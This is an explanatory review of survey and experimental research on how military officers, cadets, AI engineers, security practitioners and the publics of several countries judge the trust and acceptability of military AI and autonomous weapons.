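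The baseline also complicates the comparison, because officers who read only that the military would use a new AI technology could have pictured anything from a supply program to an armed drone. If many pictured something harmless, part of the lower trust in strategic AI comes simply from naming a serious use.

### Officers who support what they don't trust

In the same experiment, officers supported minotaur warfare significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they feel obliged to support it and expect machines to find and attack targets faster than an adversary can, which senior military leaders say AI must do. He makes the point more strongly in a podcast episode with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, saying that military culture has taught senior officers to support capabilities they don't trust.

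That may be true, but the gap is weak evidence for it. Kreps and colleagues found support slightly above trust among ordinary Americans, who have no superiors to please. A person can also have good reasons to support a system they do not trust, for example if they think it needs more testing but would be dangerous to leave to an adversary. Lushenko found that officers who believed other countries' use of AI compelled the United States to follow also tended to trust AI more. In the conjoint survey, however, learning that China or Russia used a system did not raise trust in it. These findings are compatible because the belief is part of an officer's general outlook, while the country was only one of nine details in the survey. Some officers also worried that China might have developed ways to defeat a technology it already used.

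Doctrine may also influence the trust ratings. The armed forces train officers to follow the law of war and protect civilians, and American policy has long emphasized human judgement in the use of force. An officer who gives an unregulated, fully autonomous system a low rating could be expressing an honest opinion, repeating what they were taught, or both. A conjoint experiment reduces the pressure to give the approved answer, because officers rate a combination of features and never have to say that they would tolerate more civilian deaths. Some pressure remains, because they can still see which systems are described as fully autonomous.

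Lushenko concludes that his results contradict earlier claims that military personnel uncritically defer to machines. The survey cannot confirm this because it measured only stated trust. It did not ask officers to act on AI advice and, as Lushenko notes, it did not reproduce the fatigue and anxiety of a crisis.

The Army War College has tried a classroom exercise that comes closer than surveys to measuring behavior. One group of officers planned an operation without AI, another used AI to check for anything they had missed, and a third used AI from the start. Lushenko concluded that officers needed their own experience to recognize when the AI's output was wrong. The college now worries that officers may lose the ability to plan without AI. If they do, they could become worse at catching its errors while their stated trust in it stays the same.

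### Cadets and their future commanders

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares university students to become officers. Their answers produced over 4,000 observations. In his Modern War Institute article, he reports that the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less precise systems, which misidentify more targets, especially when those systems contributed the most to the mission.

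Lushenko does not think naive optimism explains the difference. The cadets may have been making the same trade-off as the Israeli target officers who reportedly struck valuable targets at a lower probability of being right. But someone who has never investigated a mistaken strike may also find it easier to accept false positives on a questionnaire. The two groups differ in age, rank and combat experience, and the surveys cannot separate the effects of these differences. If experience is the cause, the cadets will become warier as they are promoted, but they may not if the cause is having grown up with computers.

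Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow examined cadets' trust further in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), which questions the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI. In the podcast, Lushenko says they found that cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare" about as much as they already trust AI for strategic decisions. This implies that cadets start out trusting AI less when it directs combat than when it informs strategy. If so, they do not regard the higher level as riskier. One possible reason is that a new lieutenant is more likely than a colonel to be sent into a building by a machine.

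Raising that trust through training would not necessarily be good. Adam Henschke, the third speaker on the podcast, distinguishes whether people trust a system from whether it deserves their trust. Sparrow adds that people who grow up with a technology can become less critical of it because they no longer notice its faults. He prefers the airline industry's approach, which trains people to consider that their instruments may be wrong and to keep up the skills needed to check them. The West Point cadets who rarely followed bad advice in the aircraft task show that young officers can be careful with AI, although they were a different group from Lushenko's officers and nobody compared the two groups' stated trust.

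### Evidence from outside the United States and from 2026

Lushenko describes a 2025 study in which Marina Miron and colleagues examined the views of senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. The officers considered largely the same factors as the Americans when they judged AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions. This suggests that the preferences are not specific to American doctrine, though the two countries' forces train together and share many ideas about the law of war. Researchers have also surveyed Australian and South Korean soldiers, but Lushenko thinks those studies mostly describe attitudes and do not test their causes. Outside the United States, the large experiment with Israeli personnel is still better evidence of what serving soldiers do when they receive a machine's advice.

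A newer American survey covers a broader group. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, questioned 111 national security practitioners between April 30 and July 15, 2026, including military officers, civilian officials and technical experts. Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government. The respondents supported these limits on AI:

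| Proposed limit | Share in favor |
|---|---|
| Only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI may not autonomously control nuclear command and communications | 89% |
| Ban on autonomous military action | 70% |
| Ban on autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| Ban on autonomous escalation of an operation | 65% |
| Ban on lethal autonomy without human authorization | 56% |
| Ban on AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

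The top of the list fits the idea that people accept less AI as the stakes rise. The rest fits less well, because more respondents would ban autonomous cyber operations, which usually kill nobody, than lethal autonomy. Practitioners may know that ships already carry guns that fire without approval for each shot, and may not want to give them up. The wording probably matters too, since a ban on autonomous military action would seem to include autonomous killing, yet it was 14 percentage points more popular than a ban on lethal autonomy.

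These answers measure support for rules, but another question came closer to measuring trust. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked whether operators could detect the problem, intervene and restore safe behavior if an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) went beyond its limits. Forty-eight percent said it depended entirely on how the system was implemented, and 26 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible. The practitioners also named decision support as one of the largest military opportunities for AI, but ranked the acceleration of decisions beyond human command as the top military risk.

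In a foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute that ran the survey, write that military algorithms fail where the data is poorest, where testing falls short and when the stakes are highest. If they are right, officers' lower trust in AI at high stakes partly reflects a real drop in accuracy.

The sample was far from typical of the armed forces, since more than 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, publishes a statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. People who already worry about AI may have been more willing to answer over 70 questions about it.

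### Engineers and other AI workers

The two main surveys of the people who build AI are out of date. They date from 2019 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the war in Gaza.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, conducted the 2019 survey of about 160 AI professionals. Its report, *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*, found that 38 percent felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40 percent were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. In an experiment within the survey, respondents were more comfortable with humanitarian projects than with battlefield ones. Causing harm was the most convincing reason to refuse such work for 59 percent.

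The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the larger survey in 2022. RAND questioned engineers at three Silicon Valley companies, graduates of leading computer science departments and employees of defence contractors. The scenarios varied how destructive an action was, how far from the battlefield it took place and how closely humans supervised the algorithm. According to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which compares the two surveys, respondents' comfort varied with all three factors and with whether the AI took part in killing.

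Most respondents were comfortable with AI that audits payments, helps after natural disasters, manages battlefield supplies or uses force to intercept unmanned weapons. But 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force unsupervised. RAND's summary, reprinted by the Argentine defence university UNDEF as *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, reports that only about one-third of the Silicon Valley engineers were uncomfortable with lethal uses. The two figures cover different groups and perhaps different scenarios, but the size of the gap suggests that many engineers who accept some lethal uses object when no human is in control, much as the war college officers did.

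The engineers' unease may have reflected distrust of leaders rather than of the software. They had little trust in people in leadership positions, and trusted the chief executives of technology companies almost as little as elected officials. An engineer who is confident that a targeting program works may still distrust the people who will choose the targets, and better test results would not change that. Few engineers opposed the military itself, since nearly 90 percent thought force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies.

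Both surveys had extremely low response rates. CSET received answers from 1.4 percent of the people it contacted and RAND from 1.1 percent, so RAND's 1,178 responses came from over 100,000 invitations. At these rates, even a modest difference in who chose to answer could change the percentages a great deal. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, two Pentagon offices funded the RAND study. This may have led the engineers who objected most strongly to military work to ignore the invitation, or made them especially keen to reply.

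CSET treats its own question about willingness to work on a project as a measure of behavior and RAND's question about comfort as a measure of attitude, but both rely on what engineers say in a survey. An engineer who says they would refuse a project might accept it if refusing meant losing pay, and one who feels uneasy might still do the work.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that contract negotiations between Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, and the Pentagon broke down in early 2026 over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic's objection to autonomous targeting resembles the one that most of RAND's respondents had expressed five years earlier, though a company's position in a negotiation may differ from the views of its staff. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter warning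 that AI development could outpace people's ability to control it, but the letter was not about military contracts.

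## What the public accepts across different military uses of AI

The engineers in RAND's survey accepted many military uses of AI but objected to software that kills without human supervision. Citizens in nine countries made a similar but weaker distinction in a survey that Jungherr and colleagues ran with the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos questioned 1,000 adult internet users in each country between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Surveys like this are still uncommon. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, and only 29 of them dealt with security of any kind.

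### How people rated six uses

Respondents rated each use from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), or answered "cannot assess". Jungherr and colleagues arranged the six uses in a grid:

| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-lethal** | Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Recommending safe evacuation routes from combat information | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
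| **Lethal** | Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat from real-time data | A defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention" |

These were the average ratings:

| | Supply routes | Evacuation | Jamming drones | Air strike targets | Attack options | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
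| **Taiwan** | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| **Spain** | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| **Italy** | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| **France** | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| **United States** | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| **Germany** | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| **Finland** | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
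| **United Kingdom** | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| **Average of the nine** | 5.27 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.05 | 4.92 | 4.51 |

The middle of the scale is 4, and 53 of the 54 national averages are above it. The exception is the British rating of the autonomous weapon, which is so close to 4 that British respondents were about evenly divided. Respondents in every country rated the autonomous weapon lowest. The average rating drops more from attack options to the autonomous weapon (0.42 points) than it does all the way from supply routes to attack options (0.35).

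Whether a use was lethal made less difference by itself. The three non-lethal uses averaged 0.35 points higher than the three lethal ones, but the gap shrinks to 0.19 when the autonomous weapon is excluded. In Taiwan and Spain, people rated using AI to identify air strike targets as slightly more appropriate than using it to recommend evacuation routes.

An average near the middle can also result from strong disagreement. In the United States, the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, was 1.97 for the autonomous weapon and 1.58 for satellite images. It would have been 2 if equal numbers of people had picked each of the seven answers, so Americans were more split over the weapon than lukewarm about it.

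Support varied less between countries than between individuals. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in overall support, and about half of that disappeared once Jungherr and colleagues controlled for people's views of AI, military force and world politics. Their tests also suggest that people in different countries may use the scale slightly differently, so small gaps, such as the one between Germany and Finland, mean little.

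The share of people answering "cannot assess" ranged from 6.6 percent in China to 28.5 percent in France, and about 12 percent of all respondents rated none of the six uses. These respondents were more often women, older and less educated, and they objected more strongly to lethal autonomy. The averages in the table leave them out, so they probably overstate acceptance slightly. When Jungherr and colleagues estimated the missing ratings from people's other answers, the overall average was 4.97, almost the same as without the estimates.

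### What the six descriptions leave mixed together

Each cell of the grid contains a single survey item, and the items differ in more than lethality and automation, so the survey doesn't cleanly separate the effects of the two. For example, locating supply routes and jamming communications are different military tasks, and people may approve of one more than the other for that reason alone.

The degree of automation is also unclear. Only the autonomous weapon is described as operating without human intervention. The jamming drones are meant to be autonomous too, but a respondent could easily picture a soldier supervising them. Both uses in the "human in the loop" column are decision support, in which the AI makes a recommendation, and neither is described as requiring a person to approve the system's choice. The small differences between the first two columns are therefore weak evidence of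 how people react to greater automation.

The autonomous weapon is also the only use described as destroying anything, so its low rating may partly reflect wording that makes the killing harder to overlook. But Jungherr and colleagues note that they described a defensive system and expect an offensive one would have met more principled opposition. A cleaner experiment would describe the same drone to everyone and randomly vary whether it jams a radio or destroys a vehicle, and whether an operator must approve the action.

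*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) reports an older American survey that comes closer to holding automation constant. It surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 on autonomous vehicles, surgery, cyber defence and weapons, and described both the cyber defences and the weapons as needing no human input after activation. On a four-point scale, support in 2020 averaged 2.36 for cyber defence and 2.03 for weapons. That gap is 11 percent of the scale's range, the same as the gap between jamming drones and the autonomous weapon among Americans in 2026. The matching gaps are some evidence that people object more to autonomy when it is lethal, although cyber defence also sounds more protective than a weapon.

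The level of support differs much more between the two surveys. Americans clearly leaned against autonomous weapons in 2020 but leaned slightly in favor in 2026. Opinion may have shifted in those six years, but the questions also changed. Respondents in 2020 said whether they supported developing "autonomous weapon systems" that target and fire, while those in 2026 rated how appropriate it was for a "defense system" to destroy enemy units. Answers to such questions depend heavily on wording, so these two surveys cannot establish a trend.

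### What predicted acceptance

Jungherr and colleagues also asked respondents how far they agreed with statements about AI, military force and international politics. They then estimated how each set of views related to the ratings while holding the other views, age, sex and education constant. The numbers below show how many points higher or lower a person rated military AI if they scored one standard deviation above average on a set of views:

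| Respondent's views | All six uses | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| **AI benefits society** | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| **Military force can be necessary** | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| **AI poses risks to society** | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| **International rules and cooperation work** | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| **China, Russia and the US behave responsibly** | −0.03 | +0.11 |
| **Lethal autonomy is wrong in principle** | −0.02 | −0.17 |

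Belief in the benefits of AI was by far the strongest predictor of acceptance, even for the autonomous weapon. The four statements about benefits concerned economic growth, government planning and crisis management, communication between parties and voters, and help with threats to humanity's existence. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that people judge military AI largely as one more kind of AI. That is plausible, but two of the four statements are close to national security. Someone who expects AI to help governments manage crises would easily accept that it could help an army find supply routes.

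Hawkish respondents, who see military force as a legitimate tool of policy, were also more accepting. Hawkishness was less strongly linked to acceptance of the autonomous weapon than to acceptance of the six uses together, which suggests that some people who are comfortable with force still want a human to control it.

Trust in particular countries was related to acceptance of military AI only in some places. People who distrusted Russia accepted military AI more in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, and people who trusted the United States accepted it more in the United States and Britain. These effects were small. In Finland, having no trust in Russia rather than complete trust corresponds to acceptance about 0.3 points higher on the seven-point scale.

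#### Opposition in principle

Moral opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to people's average rating of the six uses. In an unplanned analysis of each use separately, Jungherr and colleagues found that people with stronger objections rated the autonomous weapon lower and the non-lethal uses very slightly higher. People who object to lethal autonomous weapons therefore do not seem to object to software that analyzes satellite images.

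The effect on ratings of the autonomous weapon is still surprisingly weak. The predicted rating differs by only about 0.8 points between people who completely disagree with all three statements of principle and people who completely agree with them. In Italy, average agreement that machines should never decide life and death without human control was 6.14 out of 7, yet the average rating of a weapon that destroys enemy units without human intervention was 4.65. Many Italian respondents must have both endorsed the principle and accepted the weapon.

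Respondents may have imagined the system shooting at missiles or empty vehicles, since the description does not mention people dying. They may also have thought that a commander who switches the system on remains in control. Or they may have agreed with an attractive principle without thinking about what it rules out. Under any of these explanations, agreement with a general statement would be a poor guide to which weapons people will reject.

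### Why people who fear AI might accept its military use

People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing to accept its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. This result compares people who saw equal benefits in AI and held similar views on the other subjects, so it does not mean that fear of AI makes a population more favorable to its military use. China had the lowest average perceived risk and the highest average acceptance.

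Their first explanation is a security dilemma, in which each country arms itself because it fears that others will. If AI is powerful and dangerous, and an adversary will have it, going without it could seem even more dangerous. This is plausible given a 2018 Brookings Institution poll that Horowitz and colleagues cite, in which support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30 to 45 percent if adversaries were developing it.

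The rest of the 2026 results fit this explanation less well. The four statements about risk concerned unemployment, loss of control over one's life, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity, and none mentioned a foreign army. A person who worries about losing a job to AI has no obvious reason to want the military to have more of it. If a sense of danger abroad drove acceptance, people who doubted that international rules keep the peace should also have been more accepting, but they were less accepting. The relationship between perceived risk and acceptance was also fairly similar across countries, although Finland and Taiwan are much closer to a likely adversary than Spain is.

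A second explanation is that agreement with the risk statements partly measures how important people think AI is. Someone who expects AI to transform society may agree both that it will bring growth and that it could be disastrous, and has more reason to want the military to use it. Someone who thinks AI is overrated will agree with neither statement. Jungherr and colleagues also suggest that people who know more about AI may see more of both its benefits and its risks. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish these explanations with a survey taken at one time.

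Some people may also tend to agree with survey statements or choose high numbers, which would raise their scores for benefits, risks and acceptance alike. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Taiwan, the average respondent agreed both that military force is never justified and that their country should do everything in its power, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states. Some people may not count self-defence as "use of force", but a habit of agreeing would produce the same contradiction. This habit could also explain why confidence in international rules was associated with greater acceptance, the other result that contradicted the researchers' prediction. Adjusting for perceived benefits removes some of the habit's effect on the results, but probably not all of it.

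More recent American polling shows that fear of AI can coexist with acceptance of its military uses. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34 percent thought it would do more good than harm. Nearly three-quarters were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The American respondents to the nine-country survey also scored higher on risks (5.30) than on benefits (4.55), yet they found five of the six military uses fairly appropriate.

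The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose AI agents. Three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These questions were about AI in general, but the answers suggest that many people's doubts about military AI could be about the people who control it, as the engineers' unease was.

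### Whether familiarity with AI carries over to weapons

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that experience with everyday AI devices may affect public acceptance of military AI more than fear of autonomous weapons does. However, their survey measured opinions about AI's benefits, not experience of using it. In 2020, Horowitz and colleagues measured experience with a score out of five. Respondents got one point each for using AI at home, using it at work, and letting it choose music or films, plus one for each of two quiz questions they answered correctly.

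People with high scores supported autonomous vehicles (by 9 percent), surgery (10 percent) and cyber defence (6 percent) more than people with low scores did. Scores were unrelated to support for autonomous weapons. Horowitz and colleagues had expected this exception because people know such weapons mainly from films and campaigns and will never operate one.

The combined score may show no relationship with support for autonomous weapons because using AI and understanding it affect support in opposite directions. In the regressions in Horowitz and colleagues' appendix, people who used AI at home or at work supported these weapons slightly more, though the evidence is borderline. Each correct quiz answer was associated with about 0.14 points less support on the four-point scale. The quiz had only two questions, which Horowitz and colleagues thought might have been too hard, so this explanation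 needs a better test.

They also expected that people who were used to handing over control would accept automation more readily. Of those who had never used ridesharing apps, 42 percent supported autonomous vehicles, compared with more than 60 percent of those who had. But people who used ridesharing more often were also more supportive of autonomous weapons, and the effect was nearly as large as for vehicles. Being driven by strangers is unlikely to make people approve of weapons that choose their own targets, so people who use ridesharing may just be those who like new technology, even after adjusting for age, education and where they live.

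These data were collected before the release of ChatGPT, and nearly two-thirds of respondents scored 0 or 1 out of 5 for experience with AI. Using AI was then a sign of unusual interest in technology, which it no longer is, so experience may predict less about a person's views today than it did in 2020.

### Support without trust

Ratings of appropriateness measure support rather than trust, though researchers often don't distinguish the two. Biały and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed used the word "trust" more than 100 times each on average, but only about a tenth focused on trust.

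Kreps and colleagues found that Americans supported the use of AI more than they trusted it, which they called a "trust paradox". The gap was largest for police surveillance (0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1) and smallest for moderating social media (0.045). It was nearly the same for fully autonomous systems as for those under full human control.

"Paradox" is a strong word for such a small gap between support and trust. For armed drones, the gap is about 0.2 points on the original five-point scale. That would happen if one answer in five were one point lower for trust than for support and the rest were identical. With an equivalent gap in the nine-country survey, the American rating of the autonomous weapon would fall from 4.31 for support to about 4.0 for trust, the middle of the scale, while the other five uses would stay clearly above the middle.

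The same features also affected both support and trust. Raising a system's accuracy from 85 to 99 percent increased both by almost 0.4 points on the five-point scale, while full autonomy lowered both by a little over 0.1. Armed drones scored about as high as cars on both measures, so the results give no sign that a lethal use by itself makes Americans distrust AI. However, the effects of accuracy and autonomy are averages across all five fields, so they could hide a stronger objection to autonomy in armed drones.

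Kreps and colleagues tested five possible reasons for supporting AI without trusting it: fear of missing out, a belief that benefits outweigh risks, greater efficiency, optimism about future safeguards, and transparency. All except transparency helped explain people's attitudes. However, the analysis concentrated on software that replaces human moderators on social media, not on drones. The four reasons also had almost the same effect on trust as on support, so they do little to explain why support is higher than trust.

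In the same experiment, one group read only that advances in AI had produced new technologies, while other groups read about drones, cars or social media. Reading about drones lowered trust less than it lowered support, the reverse of what the trust paradox would suggest. People also reacted less negatively to drones when AI replaced human judgement than when it assisted it. That conflicts with the low ratings for autonomous weapons in both other surveys. Kreps and colleagues suggest that people may not know how drones work, or may be more open to autonomy than scholars assume. With about 144 people in each of the seven groups, the differences between the two kinds of drone could also be due to chance.

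#### Uses that put the respondent at risk

Support and trust differ more visibly when the respondent would bear the risk. In 2020, average support for autonomous vehicles was 2.41 on Horowitz and colleagues' four-point scale, while average willingness to ride in one was 2.19. Willingness to ride is closer to trust than support is, because a passenger has to depend on the car.

Ordinary citizens rarely face a comparable test with military AI. An American who approves of an autonomous weapon will probably never stand near one, and the people most at risk from its mistakes live in another country. Respondents were aware of that risk, since they worried more about the safety of autonomous weapons for civilians than about the safety of any other technology in the survey, but people can worry about strangers and still approve of the weapons. Surveys of people who live where such weapons operate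 would be a better guide to trust.

For weapons, Horowitz and colleagues asked instead about their use in a mission "of high importance to US national security". Average support was 2.31, compared with 2.03 for developing such weapons in general. The two questions also differ because one is about use and the other about development. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people always want less AI when more is at stake. Respondents seem to have worried more about the mission failing without the weapon than about the weapon making a mistake.

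## Whether opposition to autonomous weapons depends on performance and threat

Polls that ask about autonomous weapons without describing a battle usually find most people opposed. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that 61 percent of 20,505 adults in 28 countries opposed using such weapons in war, while 21 percent supported it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty banning these weapons, commissioned the survey. A January 2019 Ipsos report covering 26 countries found 61 percent opposed in late 2018, up from 56 percent in January 2017.

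Respondents read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike current drones. They then said how they felt about using such weapons in war. The question omitted how accurate the weapons were, what an army would use instead and who the enemy was, and the mention of a UN review may have led respondents to suspect a problem. In the nine-country survey from 2026, respondents on average rated an autonomous "defense system" slightly more appropriate than inappropriate, so the way a survey describes the weapons probably matters a great deal.

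Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons and allowed more than one answer. Sixty-six percent said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53 percent that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42 percent that they might fail technically. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that better technology would satisfy only a minority of opponents. But in experiments where researchers told people how well the weapons perform, opinions shifted much more than these answers suggest.

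### Adding military advantages to the question

*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) tested whether Americans would still oppose autonomous weapons that had military advantages. In the group that read no scenario, 48 percent opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them and the rest were unsure. Other groups read that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they were either more effective than the alternatives or no more effective. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, and Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context.

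The result bears on campaigners' argument that weapons most people find abhorrent violate the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war that refers to the "dictates of public conscience". Horowitz thought it was too early to say that public opposition put autonomous weapons in that category.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter disagreed in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). Her 2013 survey had found that most Americans, including most of the military personnel in it, opposed autonomous weapons. She argued that Horowitz's scenarios led respondents toward approval by presenting possible advantages as facts. None included a weapon that malfunctioned or killed civilians by mistake. She compared the scenarios to polls in which people read that torture will stop a ticking bomb. Such scenarios persuade some respondents, but she did not think this showed the public had no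 moral objection to torture.

In his reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz wrote that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had left out scenarios in which autonomous weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons without being given such a scenario. If favorable scenarios had changed no one's mind, that would have been strong evidence of deep opposition. He also argued that most people know little about autonomous weapons and may not hold a settled opinion until politicians and campaigners start arguing about them. A question without a scenario has its own flaw, since a pacifist will reject an autonomous weapon because they oppose all weapons.

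Both have a point. The experiment shows that arguments for the weapons can raise support, but participants did not hear the opposing arguments that a real debate would include. Carpenter also noted that 50 percent of respondents stayed opposed after reading the favorable scenarios, which is no lower than the 48 percent who opposed the weapons without a scenario. Either her figure comes from one of the less persuasive scenarios, or most of the new supporters had previously been unsure.

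Support for autonomous weapons that protect troops is also a poor measure of how people feel about autonomy, because a drone flown by a human pilot hundreds of miles away keeps soldiers out of danger just as well. Someone who approves of an autonomous weapon because it spares American lives may only be approving of the fact that it has no crew on board.

### How much safer the weapon has to be

Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka removed that ambiguity in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with 999 Americans in June 2022. Participants read that a UN-backed force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria had found a suspected training camp in a village. They then chose between two drones the commander could send, one whose human pilot selected the target and one whose computer program did. Both drones kept the troops safe, but either could mistake civilians for insurgents.

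With no information about that risk, only 7 percent picked the autonomous drone. Other groups read that, in previous operations, the risk of misidentifying civilians had been equal for the two drones, modestly lower for the autonomous one or much lower for it. Rosendorf and colleagues report the changes between groups as odds ratios. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone are the share who chose it divided by the share who did not, so 7 percent means odds of 7 to 93, or 0.075. These odds doubled when participants read that the risks were equal. They were ten times higher again when the autonomous drone was modestly safer, and a further 1.24 times higher when it was much safer. Converted back into percentages, the results are roughly as follows:

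| Risk of misidentifying civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| **No information** | 7% |
| **Equal for both drones** | 13% |
| **Modestly lower for the autonomous drone** | 61% |
| **Much lower for the autonomous drone** | 66% |

About half of the participants therefore seem to switch to the autonomous drone as it goes from equally risky to modestly safer. The last increase, from 61 to 66 percent, could be due to chance. About a third still chose the human pilot when the drone was much safer. This is the best available estimate of how many people would never switch, but it is uncertain because different people read each version and some of those who chose the pilot may not have believed the figures. A larger safety advantage might also have persuaded more of them, since Rosendorf and colleagues deliberately kept the risks in the scenario low enough to be plausible.

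The 7 percent figure may make the initial opposition look stronger than it is. Participants had to choose one of the two drones, so even a slight preference for a human pilot would determine their choice when nothing else differed. Many people also assumed that the drones were not equally safe. In a separate survey, 300 Americans read the scenario without any risk figures and estimated that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the piloted one. Someone who believed this could choose the piloted drone purely to protect civilians. But people who thought the risks were about equal also tended to prefer the human pilot, so expected accidents do not fully explain the aversion.

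The results do not seem to be specific to Americans or to terrorist enemies. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China for *Mind over Metal*. According to a summary by the Peace Research Center Prague, which Smetana heads, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries (*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*). It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Overall support was highest in China, as it was for most uses in the nine-country survey.

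### Responsibility and human dignity

A common objection to autonomous weapons is that nobody can justly be blamed when one kills the wrong person, since the commander did not choose the target. To test whether this worry drives opposition, Rosendorf and colleagues told one group that the two drones were equally risky and that military officers would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. This group was no more willing to choose the autonomous drone than the group told only that the risks were equal.

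People may still care about responsibility. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely to choose it. Few participants in the main experiment mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice, whereas 53 percent of opponents in the Ipsos survey selected it from a list. People may pick a concern from a list because they find it reasonable, even if they would not have thought of it themselves.

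Rosendorf and colleagues also examined the argument that being killed by a machine violates human dignity because the machine cannot understand what it means to take a life. A month after the experiment, they asked 836 of the participants how much they agreed that even terrorists deserve dignity, that only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and that an automated execution device would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously than existing methods. People with higher agreement scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. Part of that link is almost true by definition, since believing that only humans should kill humans is already an opinion on autonomous weapons. Even so, many people with high scores chose the autonomous drone when it was modestly safer.

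In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, though 41 percent thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to do so. People may therefore object to machines killing for reasons other than dignity. One participant wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". Most of those who chose the piloted drone when given no risk information said, more practically, that a human would be better at telling civilians from insurgents.

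### A Japanese experiment that stated the casualties

*Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems* (Arai and Matsumoto, 2023) found more support than opposition in Japan. In its scenario, Country A is fighting in a city in Country B. If Country A sends soldiers, 10 of them will die, along with 100 enemy combatants and 100 civilians. If it uses autonomous weapons, it will lose nobody and Country B will lose 100 people in total. Of 445 respondents, 49 percent would use the weapons, 24 percent would not and 27 percent found it difficult to decide.

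Only half would choose an option that cuts the death toll from 210 to 100, partly because many people did not accept the numbers. Thirty-seven percent said the weapons would increase civilian casualties in Country B, although the scenario as published in English rules that out. Of those who expected fewer civilian deaths, 78 percent would use the weapons, compared with 41 percent of those who expected more. Respondents may have misread the scenario, or they may have trusted their own ideas about autonomous weapons more than the researchers' figures.

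Of the same people, 57 percent would use remotely controlled weapons. The gap of 8 percentage points is a rough measure of how much autonomy itself reduced support. It is far smaller than the gap in the Nigerian scenario because the Japanese respondents compared each weapon with sending soldiers, while the Americans had to choose between the two weapons.

When Japan itself was the country at war, 58 percent would use autonomous weapons. Arai and Matsumoto say the increase of almost 10 points is not significant, but a change that large among the same 445 people is unlikely to be due to chance.

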